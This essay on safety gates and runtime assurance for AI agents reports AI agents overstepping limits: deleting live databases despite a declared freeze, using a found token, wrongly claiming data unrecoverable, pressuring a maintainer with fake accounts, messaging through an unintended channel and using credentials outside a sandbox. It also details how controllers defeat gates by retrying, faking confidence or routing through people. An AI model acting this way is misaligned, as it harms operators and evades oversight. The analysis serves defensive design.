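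A better procedure is to block access to the database for at least 90 days but keep the data. If the report fails in that time, staff can restore access in minutes. Before deleting the data, they restore the backup to a spare machine to check that it works. The gate can then enforce two exact conditions, a minimum period without access and a recent successful restore, without judging whether the database is unused. Staff could still overlook a report that runs once a year, but the tested backup would limit the damage.

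Labels can mislead both an agent and a gate. In another of He and Yu's examples, an agent trying to free disk space finds a folder called "active" among the backups. It assumes the name means that the backups are still being prepared, so it deletes the folder, which holds the only usable restore points. The command passes every format and permission check.

Sometimes deleted data cannot be restored. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

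### What a gate can specify exactly

Some rules need only facts that the gate can check for itself. Each leaves a different question open.

| Type of rule | Example | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent's account cannot delete live databases | Whether a permitted change is wise |
| Protected resources | The gate refuses to delete anything on a list | Whether the list is complete |
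| Quota | The agent may delete three items a day | Whether the first deletion is the harmful one |
| Reversibility | Deleted data stays recoverable for 90 days | Whether anyone will notice the loss in time |
| Staged rollout | A change reaches 1% of servers first | Whether the harm will show up on those servers |

Nobody can yet write an exact rule requiring a change to serve its purpose and break nothing that matters. Such a rule would have to cover every use anyone makes of the platform, including uses the operators have never heard of.

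Even a narrow condition is easy to get wrong. He and Yu give a sample request from an agent to delete old backup files. One of its safety conditions is named "active-restores-exist", but it only checks that at least one storage volume is labelled as a backup. Because the agent deletes files inside a volume and not the volume itself, it could delete every backup file and still satisfy the condition.

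### Machine-checked access policies

Engineers can specify permissions more precisely than any other part of the envelope, and software can now check large sets of them mathematically. AWS sells a permissions gate for AI agents, which it released for general use in March 2026 (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)). The gate sits between an agent and the tools it calls, and its rules are written in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed.

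The gate refuses a request unless at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so the order of the rules makes no difference. If the rules would block every request to use a tool, the gate leaves that tool off the list it gives the agent.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests. These restrictions make it possible to turn a policy into a mathematical formula and prove facts about every request it could ever receive, which testing cannot do. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples from an online shop:

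| Rule or change | What the analysis proves |
|---|---|
| Permit a refund if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum | The rule can never allow anything |
| Permit a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 | The rule allows every discount |
| Permit Gold refunds below $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum refunds below $500 | The first rule has no effect |
| Stop forbidding discounts on limited editions unless the order exceeds 200 items | The new policy allows more than the old one |

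The last example is easy to misread because the added condition makes the policy looser. An order for 73 limited-edition items fails under the old rule but passes under the new one.

The proof covers the rules but not whether the data they use is true. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the language model cannot alter. Other values come from the model's request, including the order date in an AWS sample rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. If the agent supplied a false date, a late refund could pass the rule and go through unless the refund tool checked the date itself. A gate for databases should likewise get the date of the last successful restore from the backup system, never from the agent.

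Administrators can describe a policy in plain English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Analysis of the resulting policy catches translations that contradict themselves or allow everything. It would probably not catch a limit of $5,000 that should have been $500, because both are consistent rules. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so a rule can limit an agent's total refunds only if another program supplies the total. Operators therefore still need an action budget.

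The no-bypass condition still has to hold, because an agent with a database password can go around the gate. AWS also offers a log-only mode for testing, in which the gate records its decisions without enforcing them. If an operator forgets to switch modes after testing, the agent's prohibited actions will still go through.

### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes programs from plain-English instructions. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

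Lemkin's company, SaaStr, published its own account in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr had not realised that the test and live versions of the application shared a database. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no results, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. It then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, which nearly prevented SaaStr from recovering it.

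The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, so it could not work as an interlock. Withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the live database would have enforced the freeze, but testing used the same database, so it would also have stopped all testing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised on 20 July to separate the development and live databases automatically (TechTarget). Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, describes a separate live database for each published application. SaaStr welcomed the change but doubted that Replit could yet enforce a true code freeze.

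The second case is a service interruption at Amazon in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the original report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to an AWS system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

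Amazon disputes the explanation. In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, it blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also told reporters that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" (Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

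The two accounts are largely compatible, since Amazon explains what made the deletion possible and the press report explains why it happened. Amazon's rebuttal does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role. That is a reason to put the limit in the role, where it applies to every user. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

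Amazon issued a second rebuttal in March 2026, about later incidents on its shopping site. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks both rebuttals as a sign that the company was "coping" instead of informing. In the second, however, Amazon says that one incident involved AI tools, though AI was not the cause, and admits that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have, which staged rollout is meant to prevent.

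A third deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), by the company's founder, describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups attached to it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the hosting company Railway's side. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire account.

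Railway's web page delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to both routes. Abdelwahab says an agent cannot "go rogue" if it connects through Railway's newer service, which offers only a fixed set of tools. That is true only if the agent has no other means of access, and this agent gained access with a token it happened to find.

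| Incident | Simple limit that would have stopped or contained it |
|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A separate live database that the agent could not change |
| Amazon, December 2025 | A role that could not delete the environment, or a second person's approval that the gate enforced |
| Railway, April 2026 | A token for one test project only, or a delay on every route to deletion |

The gate can enforce all of these limits without inferring the agent's goal. But the published cases may overstate how much of the problem simple limits can solve, because people notice a missing database quickly. A change that slowly corrupted records would be harder to spot and might pass every limit in the table.

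### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want guarantees that go far beyond permissions. David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes how actions affect the world, a *specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple argues on a page from the British research funder ARIA that "promising test results aren't enough" when stakes are high. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro also argue that powerful AI systems should be provably safe.

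This approach could prevent the harmful database deletion. If the world model included the quarterly tax report and the specification required the report to run, a verifier could easily reject the deletion. The difficulty is getting that information into the model and the specification.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can obtain models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and Dickson notes that engineers have understood such limits for decades. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write formally verified software but does not think this can replace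 work on the safety of AI itself, partly because systems restricted to verified tools could not compete with more general ones.

Supporters of formal methods accept that the methods' limited use in industry is some evidence that they are hard to apply, but reply that AI is making it much easier to write proofs and to translate informal requirements into mathematics. They also expect attacks by capable AI systems to make ordinary testing inadequate.

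Proofs that took less effort would remove one obstacle but would not supply missing facts. An AI that read every program on a platform might well find the quarterly tax report, but it could not learn from the code whether the finance department still needs it. Dickson's objection is also weaker for some physical systems than for a cloud platform. The physical world is messy, but the envelope for a relief valve or a cooling plant depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure. The specification for a cloud platform depends on what thousands of people want from it, even though its programs follow exact rules.

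ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Britain's main attempt to develop guaranteed safe AI, has changed course. The programme, which Dalrymple launched, originally aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). Its Technical Area 2 was to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with guarantees. ARIA stopped choosing a team for the second phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon provide many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop, and thought ARIA would probably select nobody (interview in ARIA, 2025).

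The cancellation was therefore not a finding that the critics were right. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* calls it part of a "strategic pivot". In 2026, the programme focused on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity, with Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical adviser (ARIA). Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because some of its requirements are exact. For example, a program must never read another program's memory.

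### Panels of AI reviewers

If nobody can write a complete specification, a gate can use other AI models to estimate whether a change is safe. Semantic Quorum Assurance, a proposal by He and Yu, does this with a panel of models.

The agent submits a request that names the target, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It also submits a signed record of what it observed. The system selects two, four or seven reviewers, depending on the risk. The reviewers are language models from different families with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and none of them can change the platform. Their votes carry different weights, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. A separate gate checks the signed votes before it carries out the request.

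The risk score that determines the size of the panel is

$$R = 1 - (1 - R_{\text{base}})(1 - \eta U), \qquad R_{\text{base}} = \max(BP,\; \gamma I,\; \lambda D)$$

where $B$ is the share of the platform affected, $P$ the level of privilege needed, $I$ how irreversible the change is, $D$ how sensitive the data are, and $U$ how incomplete the evidence is. All are between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters are weights. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a permanent deletion scores at least 0.9, however small the database. With a reliable undo, $I$ might fall to 0.2 and the base score to 0.18. Poor evidence, with $\eta U$ at 0.5, would then raise the total to 0.59.

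He and Yu tested the panel on invented changes to cloud systems, based partly on patterns from public incidents.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of reviewers that all use one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That is fast enough for database changes but too slow for decisions about individual network packets.

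The 0.3% figure is uncertain because it amounts to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials, and those trials were only 120 unsafe cases, each run five times. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 120 independent cases would leave open an error rate of up to 2.5%. The published 34.7% approval rate for fixed rules also appears to be wrong. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so they could have approved 41 of the 120 cases (34.2%) or 42 (35.0%), but nothing in between.

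The comparison also favoured the panel, because the reviewers received the agent's evidence and relevant facts about the platform, while the fixed rules received only the structured request. More important, He and Yu excluded 40 ambiguous cases from their main results because the evidence was too incomplete to tell whether the change was safe. The database with an unrecorded dependency is closest to those cases.

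Common-cause failures weaken a panel of reviewers as they do redundant shutdown channels. Suppose a change needs approval from seven reviewers, and each wrongly approves 18.5% of unsafe changes. If their errors are independent, all seven will approve an unsafe change about 7 times in a million. If 5% of each reviewer's errors are ones that all seven share, the rate is at least

$$0.05 \times 0.185 \approx 0.009$$

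or about 0.9%, more than a thousand times higher. He and Yu simulated this effect by varying the correlation between reviewers' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together):

| Correlation | Unsafe approvals, mixed panel | Unsafe approvals, one-model panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation between their failures but does not eliminate it, since the models may have learned from much of the same text. In a 1986 experiment cited by He and Yu, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to do the same job could still fail together. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions at all.

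A panel of different models cannot make up for evidence that all of them lack. If no record mentions that the quarterly tax report uses certain data, every reviewer may reasonably approve deleting it. The agent also influences the evidence by choosing what to look at, and if it is allowed to resubmit refused requests, it has more chances to find a version that passes. A panel is therefore most useful for refusing requests that the exact rules would allow. Its approval should not replace a permission limit, a tested backup or an undo period.

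## What a gate can guarantee whatever controller stands behind it

Runtime assurance is meant to guarantee that the safety argument for a gate stays valid when operators replace the controller behind it. Hobbs and colleagues extend this guarantee to any primary controller and to all future time. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) applies the idea to US military airworthiness rules, under which a neural network that keeps learning may be impossible to certify directly.

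If a gate's guarantee holds for any controller, it holds even when an intruder has replaced the controller with a hostile program. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions for such a guarantee and shows that one common kind of gate does not meet them.

### How retries defeat a gate

Suppose an agent may ask to open any of 50 valves, and opening any of them would be unsafe at the moment. The gate tests each request using that valve's own noisy sensor, and each test wrongly passes an unsafe request 5% of the time. If the agent tries one valve after another until a request passes, the chance that the gate lets an unsafe command through after $k$ independent tests is

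$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Wan and colleagues call this *selection inflation*. The agent need not be hostile, since many AI systems routinely retry after a refusal or generate several candidates and keep one that passes.

The size of the effect depends on whether the tests make their mistakes together:

| Valves tried | All tests fail together | Independent tests | Worst case |
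|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

If every test relies on the same pressure sensor, the tests are either all correct or all wrong, so the controller gains nothing by retrying. In the worst case, no two tests fail at the same time, and the probability that at least one fails is the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Shared faults cause most of the harm in redundant shutdown channels, but here they reduce the risk, because one wrong test is enough to defeat the gate.

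Asking more AI judges about each request may not help much. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Majority voting can even make accepted answers less reliable, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. For example, if voting raises the rate from 20% to 25% for wrong answers and from 80% to 90% for right ones, wrong answers make up a larger share of those accepted. Iyengar found this effect on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

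A pass that follows many refusals also deserves less trust. Suppose a gate passes 95% of safe requests and 5% of unsafe ones. If half of an agent's requests are safe, 5% of those that pass are unsafe. If only 5% of its requests are safe, the agent needs about ten attempts per pass, and half of the requests that pass are unsafe. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, saw a similar pattern when human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automatic checker had passed. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that had taken the model two attempts and 49% of those that had taken five to eight.

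One remedy is to limit the number of tries and divide the permitted risk among them. If an agent has ten tries and each test has an error rate of at most 0.5%, the total risk is at most 5%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that this holds even if the tests are not independent, provided that each test meets its limit whatever happened in earlier tries. It also gives a formula for lowering the error rate by majority vote. If each vote wrongly accepts a bad candidate at most a third of the time, 125 votes per candidate would keep the total risk over 50 candidates below 5%. This calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but Iyengar's results suggest that votes from AI judges would not be.

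### Certifying the whole set of permitted commands

Wan and colleagues address this by calculating the complete set of permitted commands before looking at the controller's request. A request goes through only if it is in that set; otherwise the fallback takes over. In the valve example, the gate would first list every valve that may open. The relevant risk is then that the list contains *any* unsafe valve. Keeping that risk at 5% with 50 independent tests would require an error rate of about 0.1% per test, which would probably mean refusing more safe requests too.

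A command is "unsafe" here if it might lead the plant to break a rule or leave the fallback's recoverable region. Wan and colleagues prove that, under the worst possible controller, the probability of carrying out an unsafe request equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe command.

The gate carries out only requests that are in its set of permitted commands, so the risk of an unsafe request going through cannot exceed the probability that the set contains an unsafe command. A controller that can see the plant's true state and the gate's set can reach this limit by requesting an unsafe command whenever the set contains one. A guarantee that covers every controller therefore requires a reliable set, but no assumptions about the controller's motives.

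Statisticians had already met the same problem. A researcher who tries many combinations of variables and reports the most striking result cannot use an error rate calculated for a single analysis. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) proposed making the error margins wide enough to cover every combination the researcher might choose. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, proved that protection against every method of choosing requires covering all the results at once. They too used an imaginary adversary, who always picks a result that is wrong. With only ten variables, there are 1,023 combinations to cover. This protection widens the researcher's error margins, just as the equivalent protection at a plant reduces the number of commands the operator is permitted.

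Barrier filters and some shields already work this way. A cooling gate could likewise calculate that any water temperature from 5 to 7.4 °C is safe. The controller would then gain nothing by repeatedly proposing 7.5 °C.

However, the gate must not recalculate the set after each refusal. If it takes a new noisy reading for every retry, the controller gets another chance each time, and the operator has to count each reading as another decision.

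The controller must also be unable to weaken the gate's permitted set. A gate can safely narrow that set to the actions the controller suggests. But if the gate skips its check when the controller reports high confidence, a hostile controller can bypass the check by always reporting high confidence.

### The risk over a year

For a controller that makes $T$ decisions, Wan and colleagues' bound is

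$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a limit on the chance that the permitted set at decision $t$ contains an unsafe command, and $\eta$ is the risk that the design certificate is wrong. The certificate is the engineers' argument that permitted commands and a working fallback together keep the plant safe. If it holds and every set is sound, no violation can occur. A violation therefore requires at least one failure, and the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. The controller does not appear in this argument, so the bound survives even if someone replaces the controller halfway through the year.

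A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If its operators accept a 1% chance of a violation in that time, the average risk per decision can be no more than

$$\frac{0.01}{105{,}120} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in ten million, before any allowance for the certificate. If the certificate uses up 0.4 percentage points of the 1%, the limit falls to about one in 17.5 million. An agent that acts every second would need about one in three billion even without that allowance.

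By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a controller errs in at most one in ten million decisions would take about 300 years of making a decision every five minutes without an error.

Adding up a separate risk for each decision can also be too pessimistic. If a sensor drifts for a day, the controller makes 288 decisions with the same fault, but there has been only one fault. Wan and colleagues therefore suggest estimating a range of possible plant states that will contain the true state throughout the year, except with a small probability $\Gamma$. The gate then permits a command only if it is safe in every state in that range. If it does this by exact calculation, with no random sampling, it adds no statistical risk of its own, and the bound becomes

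$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta$$

This moves the difficulty into estimating the state. If thirteen independent sensors each have a 95% error range, there is only a 51% chance that all thirteen ranges contain the true values. The estimate must also remain valid under any controller. Engineers often set error margins using data from a plant run by one controller, but another controller may take the plant into conditions that those data do not cover. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes this point about a controller that changes between rounds of training. A safety threshold measured under one version is not directly valid for the next, so the method adds a margin based on how much the behaviour could change.

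### A test with careless and hostile controllers

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guarantee of this kind in simulated energy systems. In one task, an untrusted program planned how to use a household battery four steps at a time. A trusted checker simulated each plan and cut it off before the first step that would break a limit. A separate estimate of future costs could shorten the plan further. If no steps remained, a trusted but slower optimiser chose the next action.

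The researchers used six language models with no special training for the task. Without the checker, one model broke the limits in 98% of runs and another in every run. With the checker, there were no violations. The researchers also built an attacker that had full knowledge of the checker and planned the most harmful actions it could. It broke the limits in every run without the checker and in none with it. The attacker still slowed the system, because the optimiser had to choose every action.

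A better source of plans made the system faster. In a second task, scheduling power stations, one language model's plans made the whole process about three times as fast as using the optimiser at every step, for 2.1% extra cost. Errors in the neural network's cost estimate could waste money but could not cause the system to break a limit. Zhou and colleagues show why such an estimate should not also decide whether an action is safe. If its error is larger than an unsafe action's distance from the limit, it may let that action through.

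These results depend on a checker with an exact model and an optimiser that can always supply a safe action. Both are easier to provide in simulation than in a real plant.

### When the sensors cannot tell two states apart

Even a perfectly programmed gate cannot use information it does not have. Suppose chiller A is cooling a server room, chiller B is on standby, and an agent asks to stop A to save energy. This is safe if B can start but not if B's compressor has seized, and the status panel shows "ready" in both cases. A gate that usually allows the request when B works will allow it just as often when B has seized.

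Wan and colleagues express this as

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of an unsafe permitted set when B has seized, and $\beta$ is the chance of refusing the request when B works. The quantity $\delta$ measures how well the evidence separates the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It is the largest difference the evidence can make to the probability of any decision. If the gate allows the request with probability $1-\beta$ when B works, it must therefore allow it with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$ when B has seized.

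| Evidence about chiller B | $\delta$ | Lowest possible $\alpha + \beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Status panel only | 0 | 1 |
| Vibration sensor that detects 60% of seized compressors, with no false alarms | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Starting B before stopping A | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

A gate that sees only the status panel and allows 99% of useful requests has at least a 99% risk in the dangerous case. No algorithm can avoid this. The plant can still be safe if engineers can show from its design that the dangerous state cannot occur, or if the gate permits only commands that are safe in both states, such as leaving A running. If no command is safe in both states, the gate has to hand control to the fallback.

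The database that might supply a quarterly tax report is a similar case. Blocking access to it for 90 days is safe whether or not the report uses it, because staff can restore access. The block also produces evidence of whether the report does use it.

*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper by Wan's group, shows that a gate cannot certify some commands, however many readings it takes from the same sensors. For example, suppose a limit applies to the combined heat from two rooms, but only one room has a sensor. Repeated readings can measure that room's heat to any precision, but the total remains unknown.

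*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) shows how such a gap affects an AI agent. A language model updated records through a gate that normally had information on which of several back-end systems was the right one. In the 428 runs where the model's requests stayed within the range the gate was designed for, every task succeeded. Without that information, the gate still caused no violations, but it completed none of the tasks, because waiting was the only action safe in every possible case.

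Zhong and Zhu also treat the controller's request as evidence. If an agent asks to stop chiller A only after reading that a technician has repaired B, the request is evidence about B's condition, and the gate may be able to allow an action it would otherwise have to refuse. But this requires a reliable model of when the agent makes each request. A new or reckless agent might ask to stop A without checking the repair record, so a gate that relies on this evidence is no longer independent of its controller.

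### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends partly on a mathematical proof and partly on facts about the particular installation, which can change after the engineers finish the proof.

| Assumption | What mathematics can show | What people must establish on site |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | What follows if the gate controls the only route | That no other password, cable or program reaches the equipment |
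| Valid fallback | That its design can recover from every permitted state | That the installed equipment works when needed |
| Correct model | That the gate tolerates errors up to a stated size | That the real plant stays within that range |
| Complete safety rule | That the written rules do not conflict | That the rules cover every harm that matters |

Most of the total risk can come from failures of the no-bypass condition. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding another route to the equipment during the year, and a 50% chance of doing something harmful if it does. That is a 1% annual chance of harm, which uses up the whole limit in the earlier example however good the gate is. Agents have found other routes on computer systems, so operators cannot assume the condition holds.

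The fallback must also be reliable enough for a controller that triggers it constantly. As with the demand rate on a trip, operators cannot base $\eta$ on how rarely the old controller needed the fallback.

Wan and colleagues' theorem also covers only one gate. If separate gates control a plant's cooling and its electricity supply, each could allow a command that is safe alone but harmful when combined with the other command. The risk calculation would need reworking for that case.

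Within these limits, operators can replace the controller without repeating the safety argument, but they have to revisit it if they change the state estimate, the calculation of the permitted set or the fallback. A new controller still needs performance testing, because the gate may block a poor one most of the time.

### Safe commands and longer missions

A gate can enforce its rule perfectly while the system fails at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this with simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach a goal within a fixed budget. They introduced faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint without causing a collision.

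Safety layers that checked only the driving detected none of these mission faults. Tsai and Hariri added a check that predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible. Over 108 runs per method, this raised the success rate from 44% with no safety layer to 73%. A monitor that checked only whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule detected many of the faults, but usually too late, and the success rate stayed at 44%.

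Success rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, but only to 73% with eight. In runs without faults, the mission check also rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

In all 30 runs where the mission still failed, the fallback had taken over, and in 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit. The fallback could only slow the car and keep it in its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri recommend a stronger fallback that can plan a new route, but it would be harder to verify than one that only slows the car.

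## Harm within the limits and control outside the safety layer

A gate's guarantee covers only the written rules and the commands that pass through the gate. A capable agent can therefore do damage even when every device works. It can cause harm that the rules do not mention, get someone else to act on the plant, or change the information the gate relies on.

### Damage that crosses no limit

Suppose a chiller is limited to one start every two hours, and its compressor can survive 20,000 starts. A controller that starts it twice a day will wear it out in about 27 years. One that starts it every two hours, as the limit allows, will wear it out in less than five, and no interlock will act because no single start is harmful.

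Engineers can treat wear as part of the plant's state, like temperature, and limit that too. For metal parts under repeated stress, they often estimate the share of a part's life already used with *Miner's rule*:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of stress cycles of size $i$ so far, and $N_i$ is the number of that size the part could survive. Failure becomes likely as $D$ approaches 1. If a pipe joint can survive 50,000 small temperature swings or 2,000 large ones, a year with 8,760 small swings and 100 large ones uses up 0.225 of its life, so it lasts about 4.4 years. A budget of 0.05 a year would extend its life to 20 years and still let the controller choose when to use the budget. The rule is approximate, so the joint also needs inspections.

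Permitted actions can also use up a reserve. Suppose a full water tank holds 20 hours' supply and must stay at least 30% full. An agent that saves on pumping by keeping the tank at 30% leaves the town with six hours of water. If the pump then fails and takes eight hours to repair, the town runs out of water. The staff who chose 30% may have assumed that the tank would normally be nearly full, as it was when people ran it. A second limit, on the average level over a day, would maintain the reserve while still allowing occasional low levels.

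### Many sites moving together

Some harm is invisible at any one site. Suppose an AI controller runs 200 sites, and each may change its power use by up to 5 MW in one step, which the local network can easily handle. If every site steps up at once, the grid has to supply

$$200 \times 5 = 1{,}000 \text{ MW}$$

more than it did a moment before, roughly the output of a large power station. Each site's gate sees only a permitted step of 5 MW.

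Sites that run the same model and see the same fall in the electricity price may all respond in the same minute, even if they do not communicate. The table gives the typical net change (the standard deviation) if each site is equally likely to step up or down by 5 MW. It covers different correlations between sites, where 0 means they move independently and 1 means they always move together.

| Correlation between any two sites | Typical net change |
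|---|---|
| 0 | 71 MW |
| 0.1 | 323 MW |
| 0.5 | 709 MW |
| 1 | 1,000 MW |

Even a weak correlation between the sites more than quadruples their combined change. A grid operator who has watched the sites vary independently for years could badly underestimate the combined change after they all receive the same software update.

Local limits alone are a poor remedy because keeping the total below 100 MW would require shrinking each site's step to 0.5 MW, even when only a few sites were changing their power use. A limit on the total is less restrictive. A coordinator could let any 20 sites take a full step in each five-minute period, so all 200 could take one within 50 minutes. A site that lost contact with the coordinator would hold its power use steady unless its own equipment needed protection.

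The coordinator needs to be outside the agent's control, and it should only be able to withhold permission, never to order a step. If it could order steps, anyone who took it over could command every site. The limit also has to cover all the owners together, because ten companies that each respected a 100 MW limit could still shift 1,000 MW between them. The job therefore falls to the grid operator.

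### Routes through people and other agents

The no-bypass theorem assumes that the gate controls the only route to the plant, but technicians can also operate equipment by hand. An agent that cannot close a valve itself might file a maintenance order asking a technician to close it. The order may look routine, and the technician may have no way to tell what else depends on the valve.

An AI model has already tried to reach its goal by pressuring a person. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.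 AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Telling an agent that a plant and its staff are real is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

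Operators can send an agent's maintenance orders through the same check as its commands. Each order should show that it came from an agent, and the technician should confirm the plant's condition on a local gauge before acting. The agent should have only one supervisor to ask for approval, because asking several in turn has the same effect as retrying a noisy gate.

A similar problem arises when one agent can act through another. A cooling agent without permission to stop a pump could ask a maintenance agent that has permission, and neither would exceed its own permissions. A gate can prevent this by allowing a request only if every agent in the chain could have made it directly. The gate then needs a reliable record of where the request began, but agents can make that record incomplete by communicating outside the official channel. OpenAI found that its test agents had been exchanging messages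 since May 2026 through an internal software service not intended for that purpose.

### Changed settings, false readings and wrong records

An agent can also leave the gate in place and change what it knows. The gate then applies its rules correctly to false information.

| Change | Result | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises a pressure limit from 10 to 12 bar | The gate permits 12 bar | Comparison with a copy of the settings on a separate system |
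| A pressure sensor's output is scaled to 80% | A 10 bar trip acts at 12.5 bar | A gauge with its own wiring |
| A faulty sensor is marked "repaired" | The gate relies on its false readings | A calibration test of the sensor |

Maintenance status is easy to overlook because it is often stored in an office database that many people can edit. If an interlock uses that status to check whether a command is safe, the database is part of the safety layer and needs the same protection as the interlock.

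An agent can create a false record without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, an agent clearing old alarms might mark a faulty sensor as repaired because the work order is closed. The gate receives the same false record whether the cause is an honest mistake, recklessness or an attack, so the record should come from a test of the equipment wherever possible.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

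Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

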